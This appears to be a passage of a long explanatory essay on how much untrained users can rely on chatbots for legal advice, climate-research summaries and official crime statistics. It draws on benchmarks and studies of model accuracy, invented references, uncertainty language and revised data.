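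Posner and Saran see the human judges' readiness to depart from a rule as a strength when the rule would lead to a bad result. US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes a passage in which they also argue that GPT-4o decided much as law students had, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless the students are better judges than the professionals. Like the police study, this argument uses professionals' decisions as the standard. The tenant has a practical reason to use that standard too, because a professional will decide her case. If judges make allowances that a chatbot doesn't, the chatbot will underestimate her chance of staying until the exams are over.

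Models newer than GPT-4o can also apply rules too rigidly. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark published in October, distinguishes this fault from the opposite one, exercising discretion without a legal basis. It compares each model's judgment with a reference judgment, a rigid alternative and an ungrounded one. Gemini 3.8 Flash was closest to the reference in 90.6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 84.4%, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, in 54.7%. Another 30.5% of Qwen's judgments were closest to the ungrounded alternative. A legal search tool supplied the law Qwen lacked, cutting its ungrounded judgments to 1.6% and raising the share closest to the reference to 80.5%. But the tool did not help Qwen apply rules less rigidly, as its rigid judgments went from 14.8% to 18.0%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

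In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), professional judges marked models' answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes writing a judgment. The judges said one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". They found serious errors of legal logic, which a layperson would probably have missed even when reading carefully. Another language model also graded the answers, and its marks differed substantially from the judges'.

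### Tests of advice to the public

When Kapoor and colleagues wrote, there was very little evidence about ordinary people who ask chatbots legal questions. There is more now, but most of it is about the answers rather than what people do with them.

In its September 2025 test, Which? asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its experts reviewed 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Perplexity scored highest, ChatGPT second lowest and Meta AI lowest. Laughlin describes the tools as useful for basic research but too often wrong or misleading, and was surprised by how rarely they recommended consulting a professional on legal and financial questions. All six tools have changed since then, so the ranking is of little use today.

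One answer in that test resembles the advice about deducting the cost of a repair from the rent. When asked about a builder who had done a bad job, Gemini suggested withholding money. The Which? experts advised against this because it might put the customer in breach of contract and weaken their legal position. The suggestion was obvious and satisfying, and the user would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

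The Open Data Institute's test was much larger. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 22,066 questions with expected answers from the UK government's website. They tested 11 models without search, some on 7,355 questions and others on a sample of 500. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to split each reply into separate claims and check which ones the expected answer supported.

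The score combines two fractions. Suppose the expected answer contains eight facts, and a reply makes 12 claims, nine of which the expected answer supports. The first fraction, precision, is 9/12, or 0.75. The second, recall, compares the nine supported claims with the eight facts and cannot exceed 1, so here it is 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × 0.75 × 1/(0.75 + 1) ≈ 0.86

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.87. ChatGPT 5.2 averaged 0.81, although half of its replies scored above 0.95, so a minority must have scored very low. The models rarely declined to answer, and Kimi K2, which declined most often, did so on 1.37% of questions. The models also wrote far more than needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 made nearly 17 more claims per reply than the expected answer contained.

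These scores may overstate the models' performance. The formula counts supported claims but not which facts they cover, so a reply can get full marks for recall and still omit the one condition that matters. Majithia and colleagues report that the automatic grading agreed well with people's judgments on a sample of 100 outputs, but the Polish result is a reason for caution. On the other hand, the test gives no credit for asking a sensible question. A model that asked the charity about its legal form would have matched none of the expected facts. The models also had no search tool, and a chatbot that could open the government's website might do considerably better.

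The harm from a wrong answer depends partly on whether it leads someone to take an unnecessary step or to do nothing. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly said that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order. Someone who believed this would worry and spend money needlessly, but might learn the truth from the court or the register office. GPT-OSS-20B gave a wrong account of who qualifies for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. A guardian who concluded that she did not qualify would never apply, so no official would have the chance to correct her. A tenant wrongly told that she has no defence is in the same position.

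### People who go to court alone

In the United States, more people are now bringing civil cases to the federal courts without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that these cases made up 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, after about two decades at around 11%. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, which flagged about 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after it.

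The timing and the detector results do not prove that AI caused the increase, and Shah and Levy do not claim that it did. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, who points to rising consumer debt. He notes that self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. Shah and Levy, however, report that self-represented cases stayed near 11% of all cases through that recession. The recent growth is mostly in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the work is writing a clear account of events, and not in patent or securities cases. This pattern is consistent with people using AI to write their filings, but rising debt would also produce more credit and foreclosure cases.

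More people are going to court without a lawyer, but Shah and Levy saw little change in how their cases ended. In *Artificial Access to Justice*, an account of the same research, Cohen-Sasson reports that complaints flagged as AI-written were more likely to be dismissed and tended to finish earlier, with no sign of a better win rate. A contributor to Law & Inequality's *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, who worked at a Minneapolis firm that defends clients against such suits, saw filings that looked "increasingly professional while remaining legally unsound". An opposing lawyer is not neutral, but the description fits the law-student trial, where AI improved presentation more reliably than accuracy.

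A lower win rate does not show that chatbots made people worse off. Suppose 100 people sue without a lawyer and ten of them win. Chatbots then persuade 50 more to sue, and three of those win. The win rate falls from 10% to 8.7%, but three more people have won. The other 47 have lost months and, in federal court, a $405 filing fee. Whether the 50 are better off overall depends on how much the winners recovered and how much the others lost, and these studies don't measure either.

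The studies also offer little evidence about tenants facing eviction. They mostly cover people who chose to sue, whereas a tenant facing eviction is defending her home. State and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, under simpler rules than the federal courts. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) gives the closest figure, a 69% jump in federal lawsuits filed without a lawyer under the Fair Housing Act, but does not report how those cases turned out.

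### When the alternative is no advice

The case for using a chatbot is strongest when someone has tried the advice lines and found nobody to help. The Law & Inequality article describes self-representation in that position as a necessity rather than a choice, and says AI and templates give people the language and structure to be heard at all. They may learn even from a mediocre explanation that a notice is not yet a court order, or that they are entitled to a hearing.

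But some legal mistakes are permanent. If a tenant misses the deadline to respond, a perfect argument the following week may be worthless. If she hands back the keys or signs an agreement to leave, she may have given up a right she never knew she had. Confident bad advice can lead her to take these steps when, without any advice, she might have stayed put and asked the court what to do.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different actions. She could safely take the chatbot's suggestion to write to the landlord and ask to stay until July, as long as the letter concedes nothing, because her other options would remain open if the chatbot had the law wrong. Taking its suggestion to stop paying rent would be much riskier. So before she acts, she should ask whether she could undo the step if the advice turned out to be wrong. She can judge this much more easily than the advice itself,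 although she may need help spotting an innocent-looking sentence that concedes something.

Sometimes every option is irreversible, including doing nothing. For example, a litigant may have a reply due on Friday and no one to advise her. American federal courts must read filings from unrepresented people charitably, and Shah and Levy note that these courts often overlook technical defects. Other courts may be less forgiving, but in most of them a clumsy reply sent on time will probably help her more than a polished one sent late. She should keep to facts she knows and leave out any case she hasn't found and read herself.

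### Which legal tasks a layperson can hand over

How far the tenant can rely on a chatbot without help depends on the task, even within the same conversation.

| Task | Is there a right answer? | Likely cost of an error | Reliance without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a term in the notice | Usually | Some confusion | Enough to keep reading |
| Prepare questions for an adviser | No single one | A wasted minute | Almost complete |
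| Find a deadline | Yes | Possibly her home | Only as a lead to an official source |
| Decide whether the notice is valid | Often, if she has given all the facts | Leaving or staying wrongly | Only as something to check |
| Decide whether to file or settle | No | Money, time or her home | For a list of options |

If a chatbot explains "arrears" or "possession order" wrongly, the sentence in the notice will often stop making sense, so the tenant has some chance of noticing. But she may not think to ask about an ordinary word with a special legal meaning, such as "lives" in the rule about landlords, because the meaning she already knows will seem to fit.

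Preparing questions for an adviser is the best use of a chatbot here, because an expert sees the result before anyone acts on it. A tenant could ask the chatbot to put her story in date order, list the documents to bring and suggest what the adviser might want to know. If half the questions are irrelevant, the adviser will skip them. Having the documents ready also leaves more of a half-hour appointment for advice.

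A chatbot may get a legal deadline wrong because the answer can depend on whether the time runs from the date on the letter or the day it arrived, and on whether weekends count. Someone without a lawyer should look for the date on the court papers or ring the court office, where staff can often confirm a deadline even if they can't give advice. Until she has confirmed it, she can protect herself by working to the earliest date anyone has mentioned. If the chatbot's answer is 14 days and she replies in three, it matters much less whether the true figure was 14 or seven. She should not rely on a chatbot's answer that she has longer than she thought or doesn't need to reply.

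Whether to file or settle is a judgment call, and a person's choice of chatbot can determine the advice they get. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment that collected 158,388 answers from five models about whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other side could receive full compensation. When the user was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both models date from 2025 and have successors. Either recommendation can be made without misstating the law, because people disagree about whether keeping a promise matters more than making a profit.

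Someone who asked GPT-5 that question ten times would have got the same advice each time, and might have taken it for settled law. The tenant would learn more by asking for the best case for fighting the notice and the best case for negotiating, and by asking what she would lose if either failed. She would still have to decide how much another three months in the flat is worth to her.

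## Summaries of climate research

A summary of climate research can mislead without containing a false sentence. When the council officer asks what research has found about flood risk in his area, he wants to know what the studies show taken together. The chatbot may describe five studies correctly but leave out a sixth that contradicts them, and he won't be able to tell from the answer that a study is missing.

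### From the studies to the summary

Researchers call the work of combining studies evidence synthesis. A committee listed the usual steps in *Background material* (2026), a document for workshops held by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC has not endorsed the document. Reviewers frame a question, search for studies, select the relevant ones, extract the findings, judge the quality of each study and assess the evidence as a whole. They also have to state how certain the result is. A chatbot's summary depends on the same work, but the officer sees only the finished text.

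A poor search misses studies. The software may find only papers that are free to read, or it may search for "flooding" and miss papers in which hydrologists write about "peak discharge". According to the background material, models trained mainly on research from the global north may also overlook what matters elsewhere. The officer might notice a problem if every cited paper were old or about another country, but otherwise the paragraph reads much like one based on a thorough search.

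A chatbot can choose the wrong studies even when its search finds the right ones. A systematic review states its rules for including studies, so readers can dispute them, but a chatbot usually doesn't explain its choices. It might use a study of a steep Alpine river and skip one of a flat English river. If the officer looks up the Alpine study, he can see that it is a poor match for his town, but he can't tell from the answer that the model skipped the English one.

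Extraction errors are the easiest to catch, because anyone who can find the passage in the source can check them. The model may copy the wrong row of a table or leave out the emissions scenario behind a projection. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* projects 1.0°C to 1.8°C of warming by the last two decades of this century if emissions are very low, and 3.3°C to 5.7°C if they are very high, so "up to 5.7°C" means little without the scenario.

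It is much harder to check how a summary weighs conflicting studies, because every figure in it may be right. Suppose six studies estimate how much a river's worst floods have grown. Five use short records, and each puts the increase at 20%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points (a measure of how far chance may have shifted the estimate). The sixth uses a much longer record and puts the increase at 4%, with a standard error of 4 points. The plain average is 17%. A common method weights each study by:

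1/(standard error)²

This gives the sixth study nearly three times the weight of the other five combined, and the average falls to 8%. A summary could report either figure and cite all six studies correctly. A hydrologist might refuse to average the studies at all if, for example, someone had built a dam halfway through the period the long record covers.

Finally, the summary may misstate the uncertainty in its sources. If the summary contains no caveats, the officer can't tell whether the sources contained any.

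Evidence can go missing at any of these steps, and checking the citations will not reveal the gap. If the summary leaves out the long record, the officer can open the other five papers, confirm that each reports a 20% increase, and become more confident in a figure that the best evidence contradicts. In the earlier formula, his check takes effort, c, but its chance of catching this error, d, is zero. To catch it, he would have to run his own search or ask someone who knows the field.

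### What "likely" means in an IPCC report

The IPCC tries to keep its doubts from getting lost by giving ordinary words fixed meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. The first expresses probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The second expresses confidence in five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees.

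A probability is different from the confidence we have in it. We can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and another ten tosses would tell us almost nothing new about the coin. Someone might also estimate from ten years of records that a village has a 50% chance of flooding next winter, but with low confidence, because another decade of records could easily change the estimate.

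Each IPCC chapter's authors judge the confidence level themselves, without a formula. The numerical boundaries between categories are also approximate. Canada in Changing Climate's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, which adopts the same scales for a national assessment, describes the categories as having "fuzzy boundaries". Even so, a summary that changes "likely" to "will" turns a probability that may be as low as two in three into a certainty.

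### How a summary can keep the number and lose the finding

Climate sensitivity shows how much these labels matter. Somerville (2025), in *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*, defines it as the warming expected from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, once the climate has settled. In 2021 Allan and colleagues gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. They also gave a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but medium confidence in the upper end. The IPCC's previous assessment had given a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and no best estimate.

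The middle of the old range is also 3°C. A summary that reports only "3°C" could therefore give the impression that years of research had changed nothing. In fact, the likely range had halved, from 3 degrees wide to 1.5. Most of that came from the lower end, which rose by a full degree, so the new assessment left much less room for hoping that the climate would barely respond. Even a summary that includes a range can lose part of the finding:

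| What the summary gives | What the reader loses |
|---|---|
| "Doubling carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming" | Any sign that the figure could be 2.5°C or 4°C |
| "About 3°C, with a narrower range than before" | The range itself |
| "Probably between 2.5°C and 4°C" | The best estimate, and the fact that the chance of a value outside the range may be as high as one in three |
| "Between 2°C and 5°C" | The best estimate, and the lower confidence in the upper end |

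A chatbot could produce the second version without misreading anything if it retrieved only the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements*. That page gives the best estimate of 3°C "with a narrower range compared to AR5" (the previous assessment), but it doesn't give the range itself, which the officer needs.

He needs the range because drains have to cope with more than the best estimate. Allan and colleagues project that, across the globe, extreme daily rainfall will intensify by about 7% for each degree of warming. As a rough guide, doubling carbon dioxide would eventually make such rainfall 21% heavier if climate sensitivity is 3°C, 28% heavier if it is 4°C and 35% heavier if it is 5°C. An officer who saw only the first figure might plan for 21% and think he had allowed for climate change. (The 7% is a global figure, so he would need a local estimate before choosing a pipe.)

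A chatbot could also get the central number wrong by using the wrong kind of source. The newest climate models in the 2021 report had a higher average sensitivity than the IPCC's best estimate, which rests on several lines of evidence, including evidence from ancient climates. A chatbot that averaged results from a few papers on individual climate models might well give the officer a figure above 3°C, with a genuine citation for each result.

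### When a narrow finding becomes a broad one

Leaving out a limit can make a finding seem to apply more widely than it does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that most of the models they tested did this when summarizing scientific texts, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. The *Summary for Policymakers* contains many findings that a careless summary could damage in this way:

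- Human influence has increased the chance of compound flooding, which has several causes at once, "in some locations" (medium confidence). A shorter version might be that climate change has made flooding more likely.
- Heavy rainfall has increased over most of the land that has enough data to show a trend. Without the last part, places with no long records seem to have been studied too.
- The share of tropical cyclones that are major ones has likely increased, but there is low confidence in any long-term trend in the number of cyclones. A summary might report that hurricanes are becoming more common.

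Each short version looks like a reasonable simplification. A reader who has not seen the original can't tell whether the omitted words were padding or part of the finding. The officer can ask the chatbot where, when and under what conditions a finding holds, then compare its reply with the source.

### Tests on climate questions

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) asked seven models for three- or four-sentence answers to 300 climate questions in September and October 2023. Three people with a relevant education rated each answer. Most models wrote clearly but scored much lower on completeness and on conveying uncertainty. In a follow-up that November, GPT-4 averaged 4.34 on a five-point scale for clarity, 2.72 for completeness and 2.73 for uncertainty.

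When the researchers described their criteria in the prompt, GPT-4's scores for completeness and uncertainty rose slightly, to 2.97 and 2.92, while its clarity score fell slightly, to 4.24. It is hard to be complete in four sentences, but Bulian and colleagues thought the models also used the space badly. All seven models they tested are long out of date.

Two years later, models' answers showed far more knowledge. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on roughly 180 questions that people had asked a climate chatbot. The models could write up to about 500 words and had to link to evidence, but they could not search. The researchers judged that GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or exceeded PhD-level experts in both knowledge and presentation.

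An automatic judge built on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the models' answers with answers that people, mostly PhD students and postdocs, had edited with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model. It rated the models' best work higher. Its scores imply that GPT-5's answer would win about three in four comparisons with the human-edited one.

The human experts ranked those two in the opposite order. Senior climate scientists then reviewed 72 of the disputed comparisons and mostly agreed with the automatic judge, though the margins of error are wide because the sample is so small. Presentation may have swayed the original experts despite their knowledge of the subject. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that they had grown used to Gemini's style while helping to build the test, and that they marked GPT-5 down for its lack of images.

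The scientists also corrected marking guides that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted. They thought the drafts were an impressive start but sometimes missed critical details. One draft, for a question about limiting warming to a target, left out scenarios in which temperatures overshoot it. Some drafts also repeated overconfidence found in the published literature, where positive results are over-represented. The scientists noticed these problems because they knew what the guides should include. Without that knowledge, the officer would probably have thought the drafts were thorough.

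### Whether models know how sure scientists are

In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) tested whether language models could recover the IPCC's confidence levels. They collected 8,094 sentences from the Sixth Assessment Report, each ending in a label such as "medium confidence", then hid the labels and asked models to supply them. In June 2023, GPT-4 labelled 47% of 300 test sentences correctly when given four examples. Random guessing among the four labels would get 25%, and three educated non-experts averaged about 36%. The models tended to overstate confidence in sentences that the IPCC had rated low or medium, where readers most need a warning about uncertainty.

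The same researchers repeated the test with newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right without search, but with only 300 sentences, the difference from GPT-4's 47% could easily be chance. A much smaller model they had trained on the remaining sentences got 53.7%. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more time to reason made it more overconfident.

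With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89.3% right. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more here than longer reasoning. But the IPCC's reports are online, so the model may have found the original sentence with its label.

That would still be useful to the officer. If the IPCC has rated a finding, a chatbot with search can probably tell him the rating, and he can ask for the sentence and confirm it. But if he asks how much confidence to place in a new study of his own river, there is no rating to find. The 48.7% result is more relevant to that question, and it gives him little reason to rely on the chatbot's answer.

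### Invented references and retracted papers

In Huebscher and colleagues' test, models invented between 10% and 25% of the links they gave as references, with o3 the worst at roughly 25%. Gogovi cites older work that found errors in 30% to 50% of the bibliographic details that general chatbots gave from memory. These figures measure different errors, since a model can give a false web address for a real paper. Even when a link works, the source may not support the claim it is cited for. Automatic checks could not always determine whether it did, because up to half of the sources were inaccessible, some of them behind paywalls.

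The models in these tests generated references without search, whereas a chatbot with search can copy them from a page it has found. As with invented legal cases, a reader can usually detect an invented paper by searching for its title.

A journal may have retracted, or withdrawn, a real paper because of serious errors or misconduct. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, describes a 2025 study in which Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction, so asking again would not have helped. The result doesn't show what a chatbot would do if it searched for each article's current status, but a user would have to know to ask for that search.

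A retracted paper, like an overturned court decision, may look the same as it did before. The officer can check for a retraction notice on the article's page on the journal's website, where it usually appears even if the article is behind a paywall. This is worth doing for any paper his plan depends on, but he can't do it for a paper that influenced the summary and isn't listed in its references.

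### AI and the IPCC's next report

The IPCC itself has too much to read. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, by Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, reports that the Sixth Assessment Report took more than 700 selected authors and ran to about 8,000 pages. The Seventh is due in 2029 or 2030, and by one estimate climate literature doubles every five to six years. IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline* reports that delegates approved a workshop on new methods of assessment, including AI. The IPCC scheduled it for February 2026 in Reading, England.

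The IPCC background material suggests that AI could screen tens of thousands of papers for relevance, find related work in other languages and sort reviewers' comments. But it states that AI cannot judge a study's quality, resolve a genuine scientific disagreement or assign confidence ratings, and that gradual improvements will not change this.

The evidence does not support such a firm prediction. *ClimateX* shows that the models it tested were bad at assigning confidence ratings without search, but that doesn't mean every model will be. The *CLINB* answers show that models can explain what a field already knows, which is easier than judging new studies that conflict. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* is more careful because it separates limitations that developers can address from those inherent in language models.

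There is also a reason to keep people in charge however good the models become. IPCC authors must answer every comment from outside reviewers on their drafts, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies. A reader who wonders why a finding has only medium confidence can look there for the argument behind it. If a model assigns the rating, the explanation it writes afterwards may not show how it reached that rating.

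Buck and colleagues point out that the IPCC also exists to give governments an account of the science that they all accept. Any comprehensive policy on AI would need the governments' consensus, which may be hard to get. A faster summary would be less useful in climate negotiations if half the governments disputed it.

Many readers will see the next IPCC report only through a chatbot, even if people write every word of it. Buck and colleagues warn that reading it this way could dilute the IPCC's carefully chosen language about uncertainty. They consider whether the IPCC should offer an official chatbot that links its answers to passages in the reports, but note that the model could still misinterpret those passages.

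### What an untrained reader can rely on

If the officer gives the chatbot a paper to summarize, it doesn't have to find or choose studies, and he can check the summary against the text. He can rely on the summary to decide whether the paper is worth reading. Before he uses a finding in his plan, he should ask the chatbot for the exact sentence behind it, search the paper for that sentence, and read the surrounding paragraphs and any stated limitations. He should also make sure the chatbot had the whole paper, because an abstract may leave out the limitations. Even a perfect summary of one paper would not show him whether other studies agree with it.

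Chatbots are well suited to finding papers, since a bad suggestion usually wastes only a few minutes. The officer can ask specifically for studies that found no increase in flooding, and he can look through the references of a recent review. The chatbot's list may be incomplete, but he can get some idea of how much is missing by also searching elsewhere, such as in a library database.

You can estimate how many relevant papers exist from the overlap between two searches, much as ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose each search finds 20 relevant papers and only five appear in both. The first search found a quarter of the second search's papers, so it probably found about a quarter of all the relevant papers, which suggests a total of about 80. If 18 papers appear in both, the total is probably about 22. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both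 tend to find the same well-known papers, the true total will be higher than the estimate.

The officer should be most careful about relying on a chatbot for what a field has concluded, because he can't see how it chose and weighed the evidence. An expert assessment is the better source if one covers the question. A chatbot can help him find the right passage in 8,000 pages, and he can then read the statement with its range and confidence level. He can copy terms such as "likely" and "high confidence" correctly without understanding the physics.

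Expert assessments have weaknesses too. Some readers may distrust the wording of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers because governments negotiate it line by line, though they can compare it with the full chapters. The reports are also slow to appear. If the literature doubles every five to six years, roughly half the climate papers available in autumn 2026 came out after the 2021 report. Missing those papers may matter little for an estimate that rests on decades of evidence, but it could matter a great deal for a new method of predicting flash floods.

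A global report will not establish what happens in one valley either, so the officer may find no assessment that answers his question. A recent systematic review would be the next best source. He could also send the chatbot's summary to a hydrologist at a nearby university and ask what it leaves out. She may immediately remember a missing study, even if she has no time to check the rest.

If he can't reach anyone, he can at least avoid a plan that works only if the summary is exactly right. He might size the pipes for 28% heavier rain instead of 21%, or leave room beside them for another pipe.

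## Official crime figures

Once the police have published last year's robbery figures, the reporter can compare the chatbot's number with the official table, which seems much easier than checking a summary of research. But a question such as "How many violent crimes were there?" has several correct answers, depending on who counted, what they counted and when they published the result. The chatbot may give her a real official figure that answers a slightly different question from hers.

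### Police records and victim surveys

Governments measure crime mainly by counting the offences that police record and by asking a sample of the public about crimes they have experienced. In the United States, the FBI collects police figures from more than 18,000 agencies. Its violent crime total covers murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault (roughly, assault that involves a weapon or causes serious injury).

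The Bureau of Justice Statistics runs the National Crime Victimization Survey, whose interviewers question people aged 12 or over in their homes. The survey includes crimes that nobody reported to the police, as well as simple assault, which the FBI's total leaves out. It cannot include murder because it relies on interviews with victims.

For 2022, the FBI counted about 1.26 million violent crimes, while the National Crime Victimization Survey estimated about 6.6 million. Both figures can be right, because more than half of the survey's violent crimes were simple assaults, which the FBI's total excludes, and victims said the police knew of only about two in five of all the violent crimes in the survey.

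### Incidents, victims and offenders

If two men attack three people with a knife outside a bar, that is one incident with two offenders and three victims. The FBI's traditional rules count it as three aggravated assaults, one for each victim. But if the men rob the same three people at knifepoint, the rules count one robbery. So the unit of counting differs between offences, even within one official total.

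Those rules come from the Summary Reporting System, under which agencies sent the FBI monthly totals. When several offences happened together, the agency generally counted only the most serious, so a robbery that ended in a killing was counted as a murder but not as a robbery. The newer National Incident-Based Reporting System, or NIBRS, records each incident separately, with its offences, victims, offenders and stolen property. Analysts can use it to count things that the old totals hid. In *I'm Building A Crime Data Assistant* (2026), the crime analyst Jeff Asher gives the example of carjackings, for which the FBI has not traditionally published a figure. NIBRS users can count them by finding robberies in which someone stole a vehicle.

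The newer system has a shorter usable history. Its records start in 1991, but most agencies joined only recently. In January 2021 the FBI stopped accepting the old monthly totals before many agencies were ready to switch. Nearly 40% of all agencies, including the police in New York and Los Angeles, sent nothing for that year. The FBI accepted the old totals again for 2022.

A change in the number of agencies that report can look like a change in crime. If 60 agencies report 50 robberies each one year and 90 agencies report 50 each the next, the total rises from 3,000 to 4,500 even though no place has become more dangerous. The FBI therefore estimates figures for missing agencies when it calculates national totals, but someone who adds up the raw records gets a total without those estimates.

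Even an agency that reports may leave gaps. Asher describes a case in which a police department reports 42 murders but the detailed NIBRS files cover only 38. A chatbot could accurately cite FBI data for either number.

### Did violent crime rise or fall in 2022?

In October 2023 the FBI estimated that violent crime had fallen by 1.7% in 2022. Nearly a year later, its new estimates showed a rise.

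| Source | 2021 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, released October 2023 | 1,253,716 crimes | 1,232,428 crimes | −1.7% |
| FBI, released September 2024 | 1,197,930 crimes | 1,256,671 crimes | +4.9% |
| Victim survey | 16.5 per 1,000 people | 23.5 per 1,000 people | +42% |
| Victim survey, without simple assault | 5.6 per 1,000 people | 9.8 per 1,000 people | +75% |

The FBI's two estimates of the change from 2021 to 2022 differ by about 80,000 crimes. Roughly 70% of the difference comes from the downward revision for 2021, when many agencies were missing from the data, and the rest from the upward revision for 2022. A reporter who looked up only the 2022 total would see a 2% revision and might think it unimportant, although it helped turn a fall into a rise.

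Combining the releases would be a worse mistake. If she took the 2021 figure from the first and the 2022 figure from the second, she would get a rise of 0.2% and conclude that little had changed, even though both figures were official and correctly cited. The changes per head are different again, a fall of 2.1% and then a rise of 4.5%, because the population also grew.

The survey's increase is far larger, but it doesn't prove that the FBI missed most of a large rise in crime. Survey estimates vary partly by chance, and the 2021 rate was unusually low. The 2022 rate was close to the 23.2 per 1,000 recorded in 2018. The survey and the FBI also cover different periods. Interviewers ask about the previous six months, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics groups answers by the year of the interview, so its "2022" figure includes crimes from the second half of 2021.

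If the reporter asks a chatbot whether violent crime rose in 2022 and it answers "It fell by 1.7%", that is the figure the FBI first published, and a newspaper from 2023 would confirm it. For a story about police figures, she should use the revised estimate, which shows a rise, and mention the change if her readers may remember the earlier figure.

### England and Wales

Incomplete reporting is a smaller problem in England and Wales, where all 43 territorial police forces must send figures to the government, although the national total can still be incomplete when one force changes its computer system. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes these figures alongside the Crime Survey for England and Wales, whose main estimates cover people aged 16 or over.

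Unlike in the United States, the police figure for violence is higher than the survey's. In the early 2020s, police recorded about two million offences of "violence against the person" a year, while the survey estimated roughly one million violent incidents. The police category includes stalking and harassment, which the survey's violence estimate leaves out. The police category also excludes robbery and rape, which are recorded under other categories, so it is not comparable with the FBI's violent crime total either.

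Police figures can also rise because officers get better at recording. In 2014, inspectors estimated that forces were failing to record about a third of the violent offences reported to them. Forces then improved, which raised recorded violence whether or not actual violence had increased. The survey is usually the better guide to long-term trends in common crimes, but police figures are better for homicide, which is rare and which police nearly always record.

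### Recalling a figure

A language model can recall a figure from its training, read it on a page or in a file, or write a query to retrieve it from a database. Most tests of these methods use economic or census data. There seems to be no published test of how often chatbots get crime figures right, so the results below show what can go wrong but not how often it would happen to the reporter.

A model is most likely to confuse original and revised figures when it answers from memory. *Total Recall* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long out of date, on American economic statistics without search. For the 2010s, its typical error on the unemployment rate was 0.07 percentage points. On quarterly economic growth, which varies more and which statisticians revise, it was 1.07 points.

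The researchers asked for the fully revised growth figures and compared the answers with both the first and the revised official figures. Between 1980 and 2019, the best simple description of the answers was a blend:

model's figure ≈ 0.41 × first official figure + 0.59 × revised official figure

When Crane and colleagues asked for the first figure instead, its weight rose to 0.66, but the revised figure kept a weight of 0.34. Asking for a particular release therefore helped but didn't fully separate the two figures. They suggest that the training text often doesn't make clear when someone wrote it or which release they meant.

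If a model blended the FBI's figures with the weights in the formula, it would report that violent crime rose by about 2.2% in 2022. That lies between a fall of 1.7% and a rise of 4.9%, so it sounds moderate and believable, but the FBI never published it. (The weights describe one model's memory of economic growth, and nobody has shown that they apply to crime.)

The model's errors also roughly doubled over the year before its training data ended, perhaps because people had not yet written much about those months. The researchers had told it always to give an answer, and for months after the training data ended it gave forecasts. Reporters usually want last year's robbery figures, which may fall in this period.

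### Reading a page or a file

A chatbot with search can find the official page, but official pages don't always agree. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a June 2025 test in which two data scientists asked chatbots and search tools how much the UK economy had grown in each quarter of 1973. The current ONS page listed growth of 4.9%, 0.2%, −0.9% and −0.4%.

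Google's Gemini got all four right, but the summary at the top of Google's search results began with 9.6%. Microsoft's Copilot was wrong the first time and right the second. Perplexity gave a different answer every time. Claude found suitable sources but did not give the figures. Meta's Llama, answering from memory, gave four different answers in four attempts. One question about an obscure year is not enough to rank these products, all of which have changed since, but it shows that a user could have learned little from any one answer.

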